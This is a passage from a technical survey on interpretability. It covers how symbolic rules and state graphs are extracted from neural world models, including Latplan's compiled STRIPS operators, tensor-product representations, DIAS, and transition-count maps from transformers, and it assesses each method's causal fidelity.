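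Whether the MLP result is an illusion or a failed search makes little difference to someone testing a rule. Copying the whole block would have exposed the problem in either case, and so would requiring a high rate of flipped predictions. Researchers still use the method; for example, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies it to a language model's judgement of whether a program is correct.

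Swapping one codebook entry for another is less likely to cause this problem than shifting a continuous state, because each entry is a value that occurs in normal use, although the combination of entries may be new. Nothing guarantees that Zhang's shifts produce values that occur in normal use. The direction a probe finds may also correlate with the ball's position without affecting the output.

### Replacing a representation with an equation

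In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation to a network's internal vectors without using the network's output, then tested whether the equation could replace those vectors. Because the fitting does not reward changes in behaviour, it is less likely to find the kind of hidden route Makelov and colleagues described.

The equation treats a structure as a set of fillers in roles. For the ball at (3, R), the filler 3 would take the role "cell" and the filler R the role "direction". Each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, and the representation is

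$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a grid of each number in one vector multiplied by each number in the other. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn the sum of these grids into $E$, a vector the same size as the network's own. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles by hand and fitted everything else. They then replaced the network's own vectors with $E$ and let the rest of the network produce an answer.

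They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still gave the right output on at least 97.3% of lists on average, for every architecture and task. When all letters shared one role, so that order was lost, the networks did poorly. They then replaced the representations of the input in GPT-OSS-20b, a large language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. With roles specific to each task, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

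The equation also lets researchers edit one part of a structure. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the team subtracted the product for "polite" in its old role and added the one for its new role. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Changing a word's identity usually worked even when the team edited only the vectors at that word, but changing its role was much less successful unless they also edited the vectors at later words. If world models store relations in a similar way, editing a single code position may not be enough to change them.

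These results are stronger evidence of symbolic structure than Zhang's, since the edits were designed to produce specific outcomes and mostly did. But McCoy and colleagues tested no world models, and they measured accuracy, not fidelity. GPT-OSS answered 76% of the logic problems correctly, so an equally accurate replacement could agree with it on as few as 52% of them.

McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model stores at the sentence's full stop. The network exactly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the actual vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors. They infer that the language model contains a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the equation cleans up. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a cleaned-up description can leave out errors that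 a faithful rule would have to reproduce.

The equation describes what the vectors contain, but not how the network produces or uses them. An equivalent result for a world model would replace the latent state with named objects and properties. The network's own transition model would still make the predictions and contain the rules that connect one state to the next.

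## Rules compiled directly from the network's transition function

McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's internal vectors with an equation, but the rest of the network still did the computing. Latplan, a system that learns to solve puzzles from pictures, also makes the computation readable. It restricts its transition model to a form in which the trained weights translate directly into STRIPS operators. Systems such as DeepSym and STRIPS-WM instead fit rules to what a model has learned, and a fitted rule can differ from the model. A compiled rule should match the transition model exactly, because it is the same function in another notation.

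Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga introduced Latplan in 2017 and 2018. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2022) describes the later versions and tests the latest two.

### From pictures to bits

Latplan trains on pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after one legal move. The data include no labels for the move or the puzzle's parts. An autoencoder turns each image into a string of bits (50 to 300 in the 2022 experiments) and reconstructs the image from them. Each bit is a categorical latent with two classes, trained by the Gumbel-Softmax method. Latplan then drops the random noise used in training and sets a bit to 1 if the encoder's score for it is positive.

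To solve a puzzle, a user supplies pictures of the start and the goal. Latplan encodes both as bits and writes them, together with its rules, in PDDL, the standard file format for planning problems. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, then searches for a sequence of actions. Latplan decodes the bits after each action, so the user sees the solution as a series of pictures.

One of the 2018 version's two ways of getting rules turned every recorded transition into a separate action. If the bits went from 0011 to 0101, the action required exactly 0011, made the second bit true and made the third false. These actions cover only the recorded transitions. The 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a 3 by 3 grid, has 967,680 possible transitions, so a complete set would need that many actions.

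The other method used neural networks. One network took the codes before and after a move and assigned the move one of a fixed number of labels. A second network predicted the later code from the earlier code and the label. This worked for new states, but the planner could only run the network and use its output. Modern planners get much of their speed from explicit descriptions of what each action requires and changes, which the network did not provide.

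### Why the first translations were too large

Asai tried to translate the prediction network into rules by fitting random forests and decision trees to the bit transitions. The resulting files were too large for planners to process.

In a STRIPS operator, the effects depend only on the action, but an unrestricted network can make every bit of the next state depend on every bit of the current one. If an action makes bit 9 true only when an odd number of bits 1 to 8 are true, listing the cases takes 128 combinations for that one bit. The same kind of condition on 20 bits takes 524,288. Shallower trees gave smaller files but less accurate rules.

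The size of the rule set also depends on which code stands for which state. Asai and colleagues illustrate this with a cube whose eight corners are states and whose edges are moves. If the three bits are the corner's coordinates, each move changes one bit, so six actions that each set or clear one bit cover every move. If the same eight codes are shuffled among the corners, the same moves need 18 actions. As with the scrambled coding of the ball on four cells, the network predicts just as well, but the rules are longer. Training an autoencoder only to redraw images does not favor codes that give shorter rules, and fitting rules afterwards cannot change the codes.

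### The Back-to-Logit layer

In *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* (2020), Asai and Muise trained the codes and the transition model of their Cube-Space autoencoder together, and restricted the transition model to STRIPS effects. Their first design, in which the network directly chose "add", "delete" or "leave" for each bit, barely trained. Its total error stayed between 0.44 and 0.61 on six puzzles, while their final design reached 0.003 or less.

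That design is the Back-to-Logit layer. It turns each bit back into a real number, adds a number that depends only on the action, and applies a threshold. For bit $j$ and action $a$, the trained layer computes

$$z'_j = \mathrm{step}\big(m_j(z_j) + e_j(a)\big),$$

where step gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The function $m_j$ is batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and rescales its input:

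$$m_j(z) = \gamma_j\,\frac{z - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} + \beta_j .$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the bit's average and standard deviation over the training data, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned. During training, a soft, noisy version of the threshold lets gradients through.

A bit has only two values, so $m_j$ has only two outputs, and $m_j(0)$ is below $m_j(1)$ as long as $\gamma_j$ is positive. That leaves three possibilities for each bit under a given action:

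- If $m_j(0) + e_j(a)$ is positive, then $m_j(1) + e_j(a)$ is positive too. The bit becomes 1 whatever it was.
- If $m_j(1) + e_j(a)$ is negative, then so is $m_j(0) + e_j(a)$, and the bit becomes 0 whatever it was.
- If the threshold falls between the two sums, the bit keeps its value.

To flip the bit both ways, an action would need a positive sum when the bit is 0 and a negative sum when it is 1, which is impossible when $m_j(0)$ is smaller than $m_j(1)$. The action can therefore only set the bit to 1, set it to 0 or leave it unchanged, just as a STRIPS operator can only make a fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged.

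Suppose the network has learned the effects 2.5, −1.8 and 0.3 for an action on three bits, each with $m(0) = -1$ and $m(1) = 1$.

| Bit | Effect | Sum if the bit is 0 | Sum if the bit is 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Always 1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 | Always 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.3 | Unchanged |

The operator makes bit 1 true and bit 2 false, so it maps 011 to 101. Two evaluations are enough to find this rule. Feeding in 000 gives 100, so the action adds bit 1, and feeding in 111 gives 101, so it deletes bit 2. With 300 bits, evaluating the all-zeros and all-ones states still determines what the action does in all $2^{300}$ states. This works because the layer is severely restricted. One action can express only 27 of the 16,777,216 functions from three-bit states to three-bit states.

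The 2022 version reads the effects off the network in this way. Asai and Muise instead took them from encoded training pairs, listing a bit as added if it ever went from 0 to 1 under the action. The two methods can differ when a bit was already 1 in every recorded case, because the network may set that bit even though the records contain no sign of it.

Training occasionally makes a $\gamma_j$ negative. Then $m_j(0)$ is larger than $m_j(1)$, and an action can flip the bit. The two evaluations reveal this by showing the bit as both added and deleted. For each such bit, Latplan splits the action in two, with one version for each starting value, so an action with five such bits becomes 32 actions. This had little effect in most of the trained models, but in one *Sokoban* model, with an average of 2.7 such bits per action, it increased the number of actions from 1,115 to 47,451.

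### What the exactness covers

The compiled rules are causally faithful to the transition layer by construction, so this needs no experimental test. The layer receives only bits and an action label, with no continuous path around them, so editing a bit before the layer changes its output just as the compiled effects predict.

The guarantee does not extend to the rest of the network. The layer's predicted code can differ from the encoder's code for the real next image. Training brings the two codes closer, but they match exactly only in the ideal case.

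A less obvious gap is that Latplan creates its own action labels. The network that labels a recorded move uses the pictures from both before and after it, so with up to 6,000 labels, a label can carry up to 12.6 bits of information about the outcome. The compiled rules therefore give the result of a label such as "action 412". To learn from them what happens when a player pushes a tile left, someone would still have to match labels to real moves, which Asai and colleagues leave for future work.

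A hand-written model of the 8-puzzle needs 192 actions without variables, one for each of the eight tiles in each of the 24 possible slides between neighbouring cells. One trained Latplan model used 1,263 action labels, so many of them must stand for the same action or for special cases of it.

### Preconditions

An operator needs preconditions as well as effects. The Back-to-Logit layer will apply any action to any state, including sliding a blocked tile, so the preconditions have to come from somewhere else.

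For each action label, Asai and Muise looked at all the recorded states in which the action occurred and kept the bits that never varied. If bit 6 was always 1, the resulting rule requires bit 6 to be 1. This simple method misses every condition that involves a combination of bits. In an example from Asai and colleagues, an action needs the first of seven bits to be 0, the sixth to be 1, and the third, fourth and fifth to be either 0, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0. The method finds only the requirements on the first and sixth bits, so it permits the action in 32 states instead of the correct 8.

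It can also be too strict. In one *Blocksworld* model, about 18,000 training transitions were spread over 1,908 labels, fewer than ten each on average. A bit that happens to have the same value in all of a label's transitions becomes a requirement.

The 2022 version gets preconditions by applying the same method in reverse. A second Back-to-Logit layer takes the action label and the code after a move, and predicts the code before it. If this layer always sets a bit to 1, the bit must have been 1 before the move, which is a positive precondition. If it always clears the bit, the bit must have been 0. If it leaves the bit unchanged, the bit had the same value before and after the move, which also becomes a precondition when the forward layer changes that bit.

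These preconditions translate the backward layer exactly, but they may be less exact than the effects. The forward and backward layers share an encoder and a set of labels but otherwise learn separately, so they are guaranteed to agree only if training is perfect. The backward layer also cannot express an "or" condition within one action, so the network must split such cases across several labels.

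### Results on image puzzles

The 2020 tests used three photographic or handwritten 8-puzzles, the game *LightsOut* (in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours), a version of *LightsOut* with swirled images, and the Tower of Hanoi. Asai and Muise trained on 5,000 transitions per puzzle, about half a percent of the 8-puzzle's transitions. For each puzzle except Hanoi, they set 30 problems, each seven moves from the goal. With the simplest search, the Cube-Space autoencoder produced valid plans for 137 of the 150 problems, and the 2018 system for 22. Most of the states in the plans were not in the training data, so the rules were not just a record of it.

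A third system, which learned the restricted transition layer on top of codes that were already fixed, solved 18. This fits the argument from the shuffled cube that the codes have to change for short rules to exist. However, this system also took its preconditions from a separate black-box network, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fixing the codes.

The 2022 tests replaced half of the domains. They added *Blocksworld* (stacking coloured blocks) and *Sokoban* (pushing boxes), used a photographic 15-puzzle instead of the photographic 8-puzzles, and moved Hanoi to an appendix. The table gives the number of valid plans out of 40 problems for the search method that did best overall.

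| Puzzle | Valid, preconditions from records | Valid, preconditions from backward layer | Shortest possible, backward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blocksworld* | 1 | 33 | – |
| *LightsOut* | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Swirled *LightsOut* | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 39 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| *Sokoban* | 14 | 39 | 38 |

The backward layer raises the total from 213 to 256 out of 280. The whole gain comes from *Blocksworld* and *Sokoban*, and results on two of the sliding puzzles get worse. Every plan found with the record-based preconditions was valid, which suggests that their main fault in *Blocksworld* and *Sokoban* was being too strict.

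All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because Asai and colleagues trained each system with 30 different settings per puzzle and reported the setting that did best on the test problems themselves. The figures also measure accuracy, because a program checks the decoded pictures against the real rules of the puzzle.

Planning can fail even when the state space is small. The Tower of Hanoi with four disks and four towers has only 256 states, yet neither version in the 2022 tests produced a valid plan for it. With three disks and nine towers, the better version solved 12 of 20 problems. Asai and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from rare features, since the smallest disk is in the top row in only 4 of the 256 states. Loose preconditions are also a problem in Hanoi because they can allow illegal moves, and a single illegal move makes a plan invalid.

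Standard planning heuristics, which estimate the distance to the goal by analysing the operators, greatly reduced the number of states the planner had to examine. Asai and Muise took this as a strong sign that the learned rules resemble ones that people write. The 2022 paper more cautiously allows that the heuristics may simply work on less human-like rules too. I expect any rule set with few effects per action to benefit, whether or not a person could understand it.

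### Bits that flip for no reason

A planner treats two different codes as two states, even when both come from the same picture. In *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, Asai and Kajino (2019) found that Latplan often gave the same state more than one code. An autoencoder with more bits than it needs leaves some of them unused. The encoder's probability for an unused bit is close to one half, so slight noise in the image can flip the bit. The decoder learns to ignore these bits, so the redrawn picture still looks perfect.

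Ten such bits give a single picture 1,024 possible codes. The planner may then explore the same position many times. It may also fail to find a plan, because an action leads to one code for a position and the next action starts from a different code for the same position.

The standard training loss makes this worse. It includes a penalty for moving a bit's probability $q$ away from a preset value $\varepsilon$:

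$$q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With the usual choice of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the penalty is zero when a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every unused bit drifts towards maximum randomness. The 2022 version sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, so an unused bit settles near 0.1, well below the threshold, and reads as 0. Asai and Kajino had earlier used a less principled term with a similar effect. They also found that the code of the first Latplan departed from the published Gumbel-Softmax loss in a way that happened to suppress randomness, and concluded that the early results had depended on this difference.

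The change made codes more stable under noise and left fewer problems with no route to the goal, but it had little effect on the number of problems solved. With the backward layer and the best search method, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gave 256 valid plans on clean images and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gave 248. When Asai and colleagues added noise to the start and goal images, the totals fell to 238 and 236. This difference of two problems in 280 means little because each total is the best of many settings.

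### Rules that lead to impossible pictures

Of the 270 plans that the 2022 system found with that search method, 14 were invalid. Impossible states seen across Latplan's various settings include blocks that float in mid-air or change colour, an 8-puzzle with two copies of the tile "6", and a *Sokoban* level with two players. Each invalid plan followed the compiled rules exactly, but the rules permitted a state that cannot exist.

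One 8-puzzle model used 225 bits, which allow about $5 \times 10^{67}$ combinations, for a puzzle with only 362,880 arrangements. In hand-written rules, the preconditions ensure that an action that starts from a legal arrangement always ends in one. A learned precondition that is slightly too loose allows actions that lead outside the legal arrangements, and the rules then go on applying to codes that the encoder never produced in training. In theory, a perfectly trained model would give such states zero probability, but Asai and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not achieve this.

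The rules are inaccurate here but may still be faithful, since the transition layer would make the same prediction from the same code. Correcting the rules to forbid a second player would make them more accurate but less faithful.

### Propositions with no names

A compiled action might read "requires not z16 and z36, makes z60 true and z87 false". Each symbol has a precise role in the rule, but nobody knows what it means. Asai and colleagues state that the bits and actions need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

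They nevertheless describe Latplan as solving a symbol grounding problem, under a weaker definition in which a symbol is a name paired with a referent, and the referent can be any function that computes whether the symbol is true. The encoder is such a function, so z36 has a referent as soon as training ends. For reading the rules, though, z36 is still ungrounded until someone finds out what it tracks.

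The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* used a randomly labelled causal diagram to argue that logical form alone does not make a model understandable. Latplan's rules are close to a real example of that diagram. The reply that a logical model at least leaves fewer things to label holds here, but the advantage is modest. The 8-puzzle model has 225 bits to name, far fewer than its weights, but its file contains 1,665 actions with an average of 118 requirements and effects combined, or about 197,000 entries in total. Most of these entries are redundant. A typical move changes seven or eight bits, while the average action lists 59 effects, largely because it "deletes" bits that are always 0.

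Latplan instead decodes its plans into images, so a person can follow a plan without knowing what any bit means. The images are enough to check one solution, but they don't show why an action requires z36. A reader could flip z36, decode the result and look for what changed. Lu's code swaps in IRIS suggest that this may not work well, because the effect of one code there depended on the others.

### Cleaner bits, opaque predictor

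Better training might give bits that are easier to name. Bizzaro and Serafini (2026), in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, train a Boolean world model without reconstructing images. Their encoder turns an image into bits, and a predictor uses those bits and the agent's action to predict the next bits.

Because the network doesn't have to reconstruct images, it could give every image the same code, which would be trivial to predict. Four extra loss terms prevent this and shape the code. One makes each bit vary across images, two discourage pairs and triples of bits from varying together, and a locality term favours transitions that flip only a few bits, for example between one and six. For each batch, the predictor first trains on hard bits, which are the inputs it receives in use, and then trains jointly with the encoder on probabilities.

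Bizzaro and Serafini tested 64-bit codes on an 8-puzzle with new digit images in every frame. A linear probe identified the tile in each cell correctly 93% of the time from the encoded image and 86% of the time from the bits predicted one step ahead. If errors in different cells were independent, 86% accuracy per cell would make the whole predicted board correct only about a quarter of the time. Without the term that makes bits vary, accuracy fell to 12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among nine values. Without the locality term, accuracy fell only slightly on clean images but dropped from 95% to 38% on noisy ones.

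The predictor is not readable because it is an ordinary neural network with hidden layers. The locality term limits how many bits change, but not what the change depends on, so if six bits flip, which six may depend on all 64. Bizzaro and Serafini leave the readability of the transition function to future work. The probe results also don't show that individual bits have meanings, because a linear probe can combine all 64 to read one tile. A natural next experiment would be to replace their predictor with a Back-to-Logit layer and see whether codes trained with their method yield shorter rules than Latplan's.

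### Letting the network choose the objects

Latplan's bits describe the whole picture, so adding one block to *Blocksworld* requires retraining from scratch. Hand-written rules avoid this by using variables, so that a relation such as *on(x, y)* applies to any two blocks. Asai proposed FOSAE, an autoencoder that learns such relations, in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (2019).

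FOSAE starts from a list of objects already separated from the image, each described by a vector $o_n$. For every argument of a relation, the network gives each object a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_n$. The argument is the weighted sum

$$g = \sum_n w_n\, o_n .$$

At a low softmax temperature, the sum is nearly equal to a single object. A small network then takes the chosen objects and outputs true or false. Asai tried this on the 8-puzzle and *Blocksworld* and found that some of the learned relations were recognisably spatial.

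FOSAE partly grounds the symbols. Instead of "z36 is true", a reader gets "relation 3 holds between the red block and the green one", and can collect examples to guess what relation 3 is. The relation still has no name, and something outside FOSAE has to find the objects.

Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, select objects in a related way, but their system, DIAS, is given the names from the start. It receives the complete symbolic state before and after each action, such as a list of which block is on which, along with the action's name but not the objects involved. For instance, it may be told that an "unstack" occurred but not which block moved.

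DIAS uses a graph neural network to compute a vector for each object from the facts about it and the changes to those facts. Each action has up to five slots, and DIAS matches objects to slots so that no object fills more than one. For every relation and every choice of slots, a softmax gives the probabilities that the action adds the fact, deletes it or does neither. A similar set of probabilities covers preconditions. DIAS trains all of this by predicting the next state. It then keeps every entry with a probability above one half, which produces a set of operators with variables.

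Reiter and colleagues trained on one small problem in each of 14 standard planning domains. On larger problems, they then compared the states reachable in one step under the learned operators with those reachable under the true operators. In 9 domains, all ten training runs reproduced the true behaviour exactly on the test states. Across all 14 domains, 110 of 140 runs did.

The failures come mostly from the data. In *Sokoban*, 2 of 10 runs succeeded, because random play soon pushes boxes into corners where little more can happen. When a "pull" action that undoes pushes was added, all ten succeeded. In *Satellite*, where no run succeeded, 78% of the recorded "take image" actions changed nothing. DIAS can explain a lack of change equally well by an unmet precondition, so those records cannot rule out a false precondition.

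Learned operators can behave like the originals but be written differently. Across the domains, a typical set of learned operators contained 915 negative preconditions on changeable facts, while the originals had 8. Most of these are harmless because they hold whenever the action is possible anyway, but they make the operators harder to read.

Reiter and colleagues also replaced the add-and-delete probabilities with an ordinary neural network, which can express more complicated effects but cannot be compiled into operators. The number of exact runs fell from 110 to 82. Restricting the model to add-and-delete probabilities made the rules easier to learn as well as readable, at least in domains that follow STRIPS rules.

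DIAS needs people to name every relation and supply clean states in advance. A system learning from images would have neither. When Reiter and colleagues randomly flipped an average of one fact per transition, half of the 14 domains had no exact run. A perception network whose bits are as unstable as Latplan's could easily introduce that much noise.

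## State graphs and finite-state machines built by counting code transitions

Asai and colleagues could read rules off Latplan's weights only because they had severely restricted its transition layer. Most networks with discrete codes have no such layer, but anyone can run the network, record which code follows which, and draw the transitions as a graph. This requires neither the weights nor names for the codes. However, the graph only describes the transitions that were recorded, and the network may compute the next code in a way the graph doesn't show.

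### Counts and thresholds

Suppose an agent moves between a hall, a kitchen and a cellar by pressing left or right. The door from the kitchen to the cellar is usually shut. A network gives each room a code, and a recording of 1,000 steps produces these counts:

| Code now | Action | Next code | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (hall) | left | 12 | 236 | Hit the wall |
| 12 | right | 7 | 250 | Entered the kitchen |
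| 12 | right | 31 | 2 | Entered the kitchen, but the network gave the wrong code |
| 7 (kitchen) | left | 12 | 250 | Entered the hall |
| 7 | right | 7 | 226 | Found the door shut |
| 7 | right | 31 | 11 | Found the door open |
| 31 (cellar) | left | 7 | 11 | Entered the kitchen |
| 31 | left | 12 | 2 | Entered the hall after the wrong code |
| 31 | right | 31 | 12 | Hit the wall |

Rare entries are often errors, so the usual next step is to delete every entry below some fraction of the largest count. With a 10% threshold, an entry needs a count of at least 25, and only the four large ones remain. The resulting graph covers 97.5% of the recorded steps and predicts 98.7% of those correctly, but it omits the cellar, so a planner using it would find no route there.

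A threshold of 4% would give the right graph, but the counts alone can't show that 4% is the right choice. If the door had opened twice and the network had given the wrong code 11 times, the same threshold would keep the errors and delete the door. Dividing each count by the total for its code and action doesn't solve the problem either, because the open door then has a share of 4.6%, while the false step from the cellar to the hall has 15%.

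### Rooms where many places look alike

In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used counting to extract maps from a transformer. They generated random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 cells. The agent sees only the colour of its current cell, which is one of four, and each room contains two identical patches of 4 by 4 cells. Because many cells look the same, the network has to work out the agent's position from the colours and actions so far.

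The transformer reads colours and actions alternately. At each colour $x_n$ it produces a vector, which the model replaces with the nearest of 1,000 codebook entries, as in van den Oord's autoencoder. A small network then predicts the next colour from this code and the next action. The transformer has not yet received that action when it produces the vector, so the code must hold enough information to predict the result of each of the four possible moves.

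That is still not enough to identify a cell. Each of the four moves leads to one of four colours, which allows $4^4 = 256$ combinations, fewer than the 300 cells. Some cells must therefore share a combination, and a network that predicts one step ahead can give them the same code without predicting less accurately. The duplicated patch adds more such cells, since the four cells in its middle have the same neighbours in both copies.

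Dedieu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to make the code predict the next three colours, given the next three actions but none of the colours in between. Two steps are enough to leave the patch from its middle, so the two copies now need different codes if their surroundings differ. This is the Myhill–Nerode idea of distinguishing states by longer continuations. The second was to make the code predict the next code as well as the next colour.

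To build the map, the team counted how often code $i$ and action $j$ led to code $k$, giving a table $C_{ijk}$. For each pair of codes they kept only the most frequent action, $j^*$, and drew an arrow if

$$C_{ij^*k} \ge 0.1 \times \max C ,$$

where the maximum runs over the whole table. Keeping one action per arrow costs little here. In a corner, two moves leave the agent where it is and the graph records only one of them, but this affects just 4 of the 1,200 combinations of cell and action.

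The 10% threshold also suits this setting. The training data contain 2,048 walks of 400 observations, so each real transition occurs about 680 times on average, far above the cut-off. A skilled game-playing agent would visit some states thousands of times and others almost never, so the same threshold could remove many of the game's real transitions.

### Good predictions from bad maps

For the planning tests, the agent walked 400 steps through a room. The model then had to find a shorter path from the agent's position at step 50 to its position at step 350, without being told either position. An ordinary shortest-path program searched the extracted maps. The table gives averages over ten rooms.

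| Model | Next colour correct | Planning problems solved | Distance from true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without codes | 99.0% | 29.5% | – |
| Codes predict one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 0.532 |
| Codes predict one step and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.118 |
| Codes predict three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| The same, with four codebooks | 99.0% | 96.6% | 0.186 |

The last column is a normalised edit distance, based on the number of additions and deletions needed to turn one graph into the other. It is 0 for identical graphs. Finding the smallest number of edits is impractical for graphs of this size, so the figures come from a 15-minute search and may be too high.

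Whenever a model with codes solved a problem, it found a shortest path. The plain transformer's successful paths were about 17 times too long, but its search method was much weaker. The researchers sampled random walks from it and checked whether any seemed to reach the target. The comparison shows that a graph is far easier to search than a network, but not that the plain transformer lacked the information.

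Codes that predict one step ahead and codes that predict three have almost the same next-colour accuracy, but the one-step codes give an almost useless map and the three-step codes give an almost perfect one. When two distant cells share a code, the graph has a single node for both, and the planner finds a shortcut through that node that doesn't exist in the room.

Edit distance can miss this fault too, because a few false connections add little to the distance, but a search for the shortest path will use them whenever they shorten the route. In rooms with 12 colours, Dedieu and colleagues found that one-step codes from four codebooks gave a map with an edit distance of only 0.033 that solved 59% of the problems, while three-step codes gave a map with a distance of 0.160 that solved 99.75%. In the example they illustrate, one-step training produced just four merged nodes.

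The method also worked in simulated 3D rooms, where the agent saw images from its own viewpoint. The team first sorted the images into 128 clusters, so the transformer still received categories rather than pixels. With four codebooks and three-step prediction, the maps solved 99.95% of the problems. The maps had four nodes for each location, one for each direction the agent could face.

The four codebooks did not divide the information in a readable way, such as one for location and another for direction. A simple classifier could predict a codebook's code from the other three 85% of the time in the coloured rooms and 99% of the time in the 3D ones. The nodes are therefore labels for whole situations, and no single code could stand for direction in a rule about direction alone.

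### What the map describes

It is tempting to read an arrow from node 12 to node 7 as a step the network takes. The network has no such step. If $s_n$ is the code at step $n$ and $d_{s_n}$ its codebook vector, the two relevant computations are

$$\hat x_{n+1} = f(d_{s_n}, a_n), \qquad s_{n+1} = \phi\big(T(x_1, a_1, \dots, x_n, a_n, x_{n+1})\big),$$

where $f$ is the small prediction network, $T$ the transformer and $\phi$ the codebook lookup. The predicted colour depends on the current code and action. The next code depends on the entire history of colours and actions, and the current code is not among its inputs.

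The map is not causally faithful as an account of how codes change, because the transformer computes each code from the input history, not from the previous code. Suppose a tester replaces the code for one cell with the code for a cell across the room. The predicted colour changes to match the new cell, and according to the map the agent should next be beside that cell. But when the next real colour arrives, the transformer computes the next code from the unedited history, which still places the agent in its old position. This follows from the architecture, without any experiment. In a rollout, the edit could have some effect because the predicted colour becomes the next input, but the rest of the history would still indicate the old position.

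The prediction network is much easier to describe exactly. With one codebook, it takes one of only 1,000 codes and one of four actions as input, so 4,000 evaluations would give a complete table of the colours it predicts, without any counting or threshold.

In Dedieu's transformer, two histories can share a code and then receive different codes after the same action and colour. This can't happen with the hidden state of a recurrent network, the memory it carries from step to step. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the input, so two histories that reach the same state must have the same future given the same inputs. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts a finite-state machine from a recurrent network by following its hidden state after each possible input and treating identical states as one.

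Training the code to predict its successor narrows this gap. Dedieu and colleagues keep a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the main network's. An extra network $g$ tries to predict the teacher's next codebook vector from the current code and action:

$$L_{\text{enc}} = \left\lVert \frac{g(d_{s_n}, a_n)}{\lVert g(d_{s_n}, a_n)\rVert} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{d^{\text{teacher}}_{s_{n+1}}}{\lVert d^{\text{teacher}}_{s_{n+1}}\rVert}\right] \right\rVert^2 .$$

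This loss pushes the network towards codes that, together with the action, determine the next code, as the graph requires. However, $g$ is used only to train the codes, and in use the network still computes each code from the history. One could run $g$ by itself, looking up the codebook entry nearest to its output at each step, and compare the resulting sequence of codes with the graph. A close match would show that the graph describes $g$, but not that it describes the transformer.

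Merging codes also widens the gap. The four codebooks give each observation four codes, and the team treats two sets of four as the same if they differ in at most one code. They then drop nodes with fewer than two incoming or outgoing neighbours, which suits an open room better than a corridor with a dead end. Finally, they assign each discarded code to the surviving node with the most similar recorded transitions. A node in the finished map may therefore stand for several codes that the prediction network treats differently.

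Early in a walk, the network has seen too few colours to locate the agent, and it uses many rare codes that seem to represent this uncertainty. The threshold discards most of these codes, so the map mainly describes the network after it has located the agent. Assigning the rare codes to the remaining nodes includes them in the map, but a code that seemed to mean "one of several places" then stands for a single place.

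Dedieu and colleagues measured how often the three-step model jumped between nodes that are not neighbours on its own map. The rate was about 5% of steps around the 20th observation and settled at about 0.75% after the 100th. In one stretch of ten steps, the model jumped five times while predicting every colour correctly. They attribute the jumps to the assignment of discarded codes, and say that a lower threshold should remove them but would make the map less accurate.

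The jump rate measures fidelity almost directly, but leniently. A step passes if it leads to any neighbour, even if the map gives a different neighbour for the action taken. The real disagreement between map and network is therefore at least 0.75%.

Counting transitions is better justified when the model computes each code from the previous one. The predictor in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) takes only the current code and action and gives probabilities for the next code. Bizzaro and Serafini's Boolean predictor also takes only the current state and action. A graph of either predictor's outputs would describe an update that the model performs. But the counts would have to come from those outputs, because the codes of successive real images record what the environment did, whether or not the predictor would have predicted it correctly.

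### A good table from an untrained network

Counts taken from real sequences might produce a good transition table even if the network has learned nothing. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with small transformers trained on sequences from a known random process. The process has four hidden states with fixed transition probabilities, and each state emits one of six symbols. In the easy condition, three of the states each emit their own symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard condition, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

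These transformers have no codebook, so X grouped their internal vectors into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and counted transitions between them on new sequences. The table gives the average KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and those estimated from the counts, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Condition | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
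|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

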